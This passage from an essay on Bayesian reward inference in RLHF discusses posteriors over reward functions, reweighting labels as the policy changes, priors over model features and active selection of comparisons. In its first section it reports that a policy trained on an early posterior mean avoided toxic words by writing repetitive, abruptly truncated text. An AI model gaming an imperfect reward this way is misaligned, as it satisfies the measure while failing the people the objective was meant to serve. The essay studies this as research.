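*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a posterior to work out what a model learned to pursue. The researchers took language models that RLHF had made less toxic and paired their text with text from the original models. They then inferred which reward function would favor the less toxic versions. The reward was a weighted sum of a language model's features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and a Bradley-Terry likelihood. They added the evidence in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

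They then trained the original model against the mean of each round's posterior. With the mean from the first round, the policy avoided toxic words by writing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. With means from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did under the classifier that had supplied the original reward. A developer can therefore treat a wide posterior as a reason to delay optimization. But the later rounds also had more data, so a point estimate might have improved in the same way. The method also doesn't specify how narrow the posterior should be before optimization starts.

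Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula for the variance, which is a sum of squared features when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the posterior treats the weights as independent. That sum grows as a text moves away from the average. The correlation shows that the method flags unusual texts, but not that its rewards are wrong in proportion to the variance.

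Bou and colleagues infer a reward that describes a model's training objective. Auditors are right to ask about that objective, but an accurate posterior over it could still describe something people don't want.

### When the policy leaves its labels behind

Ackermann and colleagues keep a point estimate and correct it for changes in the policy by reweighting the old labels. If the new policy is three times as likely to write the chosen response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the label gets six times the weight before they flatten the weights.

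They repeated their summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 Nano as both rater and judge. The win rate against reference summaries was 57.0% with standard training and 70.4% after three rounds of their method. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a gold reward model, but this version doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of moving the KL penalty's reference point.

In exact Bayesian inference with a correct likelihood, the labels would need no such weights, because the probability that a rater prefers one response to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. The posterior would be wider for responses unlike those in the data. But if the network can't represent people's preferences exactly, an ordinary posterior needs the same correction as a point estimate.

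### What the prior says about people

In the earlier example of a user who wants either accuracy or a confident tone, the prior was a claim about that user, and someone who knew the user could dispute it. A Gaussian prior over network weights is much harder to dispute. Bou and colleagues use one that treats all features as equally important, but the features are unnamed internal quantities of a language model, so a developer can't tell from the prior whether it favors honesty over politeness. The same prior over another language model's features would also favor different reward functions, much as reward models built on Gemma and Llama ranked words differently after identical training.

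The prior must also include a reward function close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a Lavaland where the robot sees each terrain only as a color code. A weighted sum of red, green and blue probably can't express what Alice wants, so no amount of evidence would teach the robot her preferences.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the Lavaland work, assumes only that there is a prior over true reward functions and that someone can approximately compute the posterior. Both assumptions are demanding for a large language model. The Bayesian preference inference experiment adjusted 6 million parameters, and a Laplace posterior over all of them would require a matrix with 36 trillion entries. The researchers therefore limited the posterior to the 512 parameters of the last layer, which require about 262,000 entries. The ensemble that Asghari and colleagues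 used added well under 5% to the size of their reward model. These methods stay small by treating most of the network as certain.

A full Bradley-Terry posterior is practical when there are few items to compare. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) compute one for ranking student essays, where each essay has its own score and teachers can compare it many times. They prove that the posterior converges to the true scores even when an algorithm picks the comparisons, as long as every pair keeps receiving at least a fixed share of them. With a thousand essays, this condition already covers 499,500 pairs. RLHF datasets rarely repeat a pair, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

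### Informative questions can be hard to answer

Jayasinghe and colleagues also found that replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses hardly affected the ranking when other noise was moderate. But a more exact posterior with the same likelihood doesn't correct errors that raters share, such as judging by tone when they can't check the facts. Asking the user before acting doesn't help either if the user can't tell which of two answers is correct.

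Choosing which pairs to label based on uncertainty may even make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that selecting questions only for their informativeness can produce questions that people find hard to answer. If an ensemble's predictions for a pair differ because one response contains a subtle mistake, raters may miss the mistake too. A label that is right 75% of the time provides about 27 times as much evidence, measured by the expected change in log odds, as one that is right 55% of the time. A selection rule based on equal rater reliability would give both labels the same value. The simulated raters in the experiments by Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues did not have this difficulty, because their choices followed the learner's own likelihood.

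### Better data, larger models or a better posterior

A developer with a fixed budget might reasonably spend it on something other than a full posterior. In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, collecting labels on the current policy's responses brought a large gain without any uncertainty estimate. Bai and colleagues also improved their policy by labeling newer responses, using a single reward model. Every method that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested eventually stopped improving, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity, and choosing labels better doesn't increase that capacity.

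Saving labels may also matter less than a tenfold gain suggests. If the best achievable reward grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, as Aouad and colleagues found, going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 raises it by only 11%. Extra labels may cost very little when a language model supplies them.

A larger reward model raises the limit on what can be learned from the labels, while a posterior can be used to select which comparisons to label, so that a good selection rule reaches that limit with fewer labels. When the raters are doctors or lawyers, reducing the number of labels needed from 200,000 to 20,000 may determine whether anyone collects them at all.

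The value of asking the user is a stronger argument for a posterior over preferences, because more labels from other people can't replace the user's answer. With unlimited labels, a reward model could learn that exactly 75% of users want one answer and 25% want another. That still wouldn't show which answer the current user wants, so the assistant would face the same choice between guessing, with a value of 0.75, and asking, with a value of 0.9. A policy trained on whole conversations could learn when to ask without an explicit posterior over network weights, provided that its training rewards what happens after the question.
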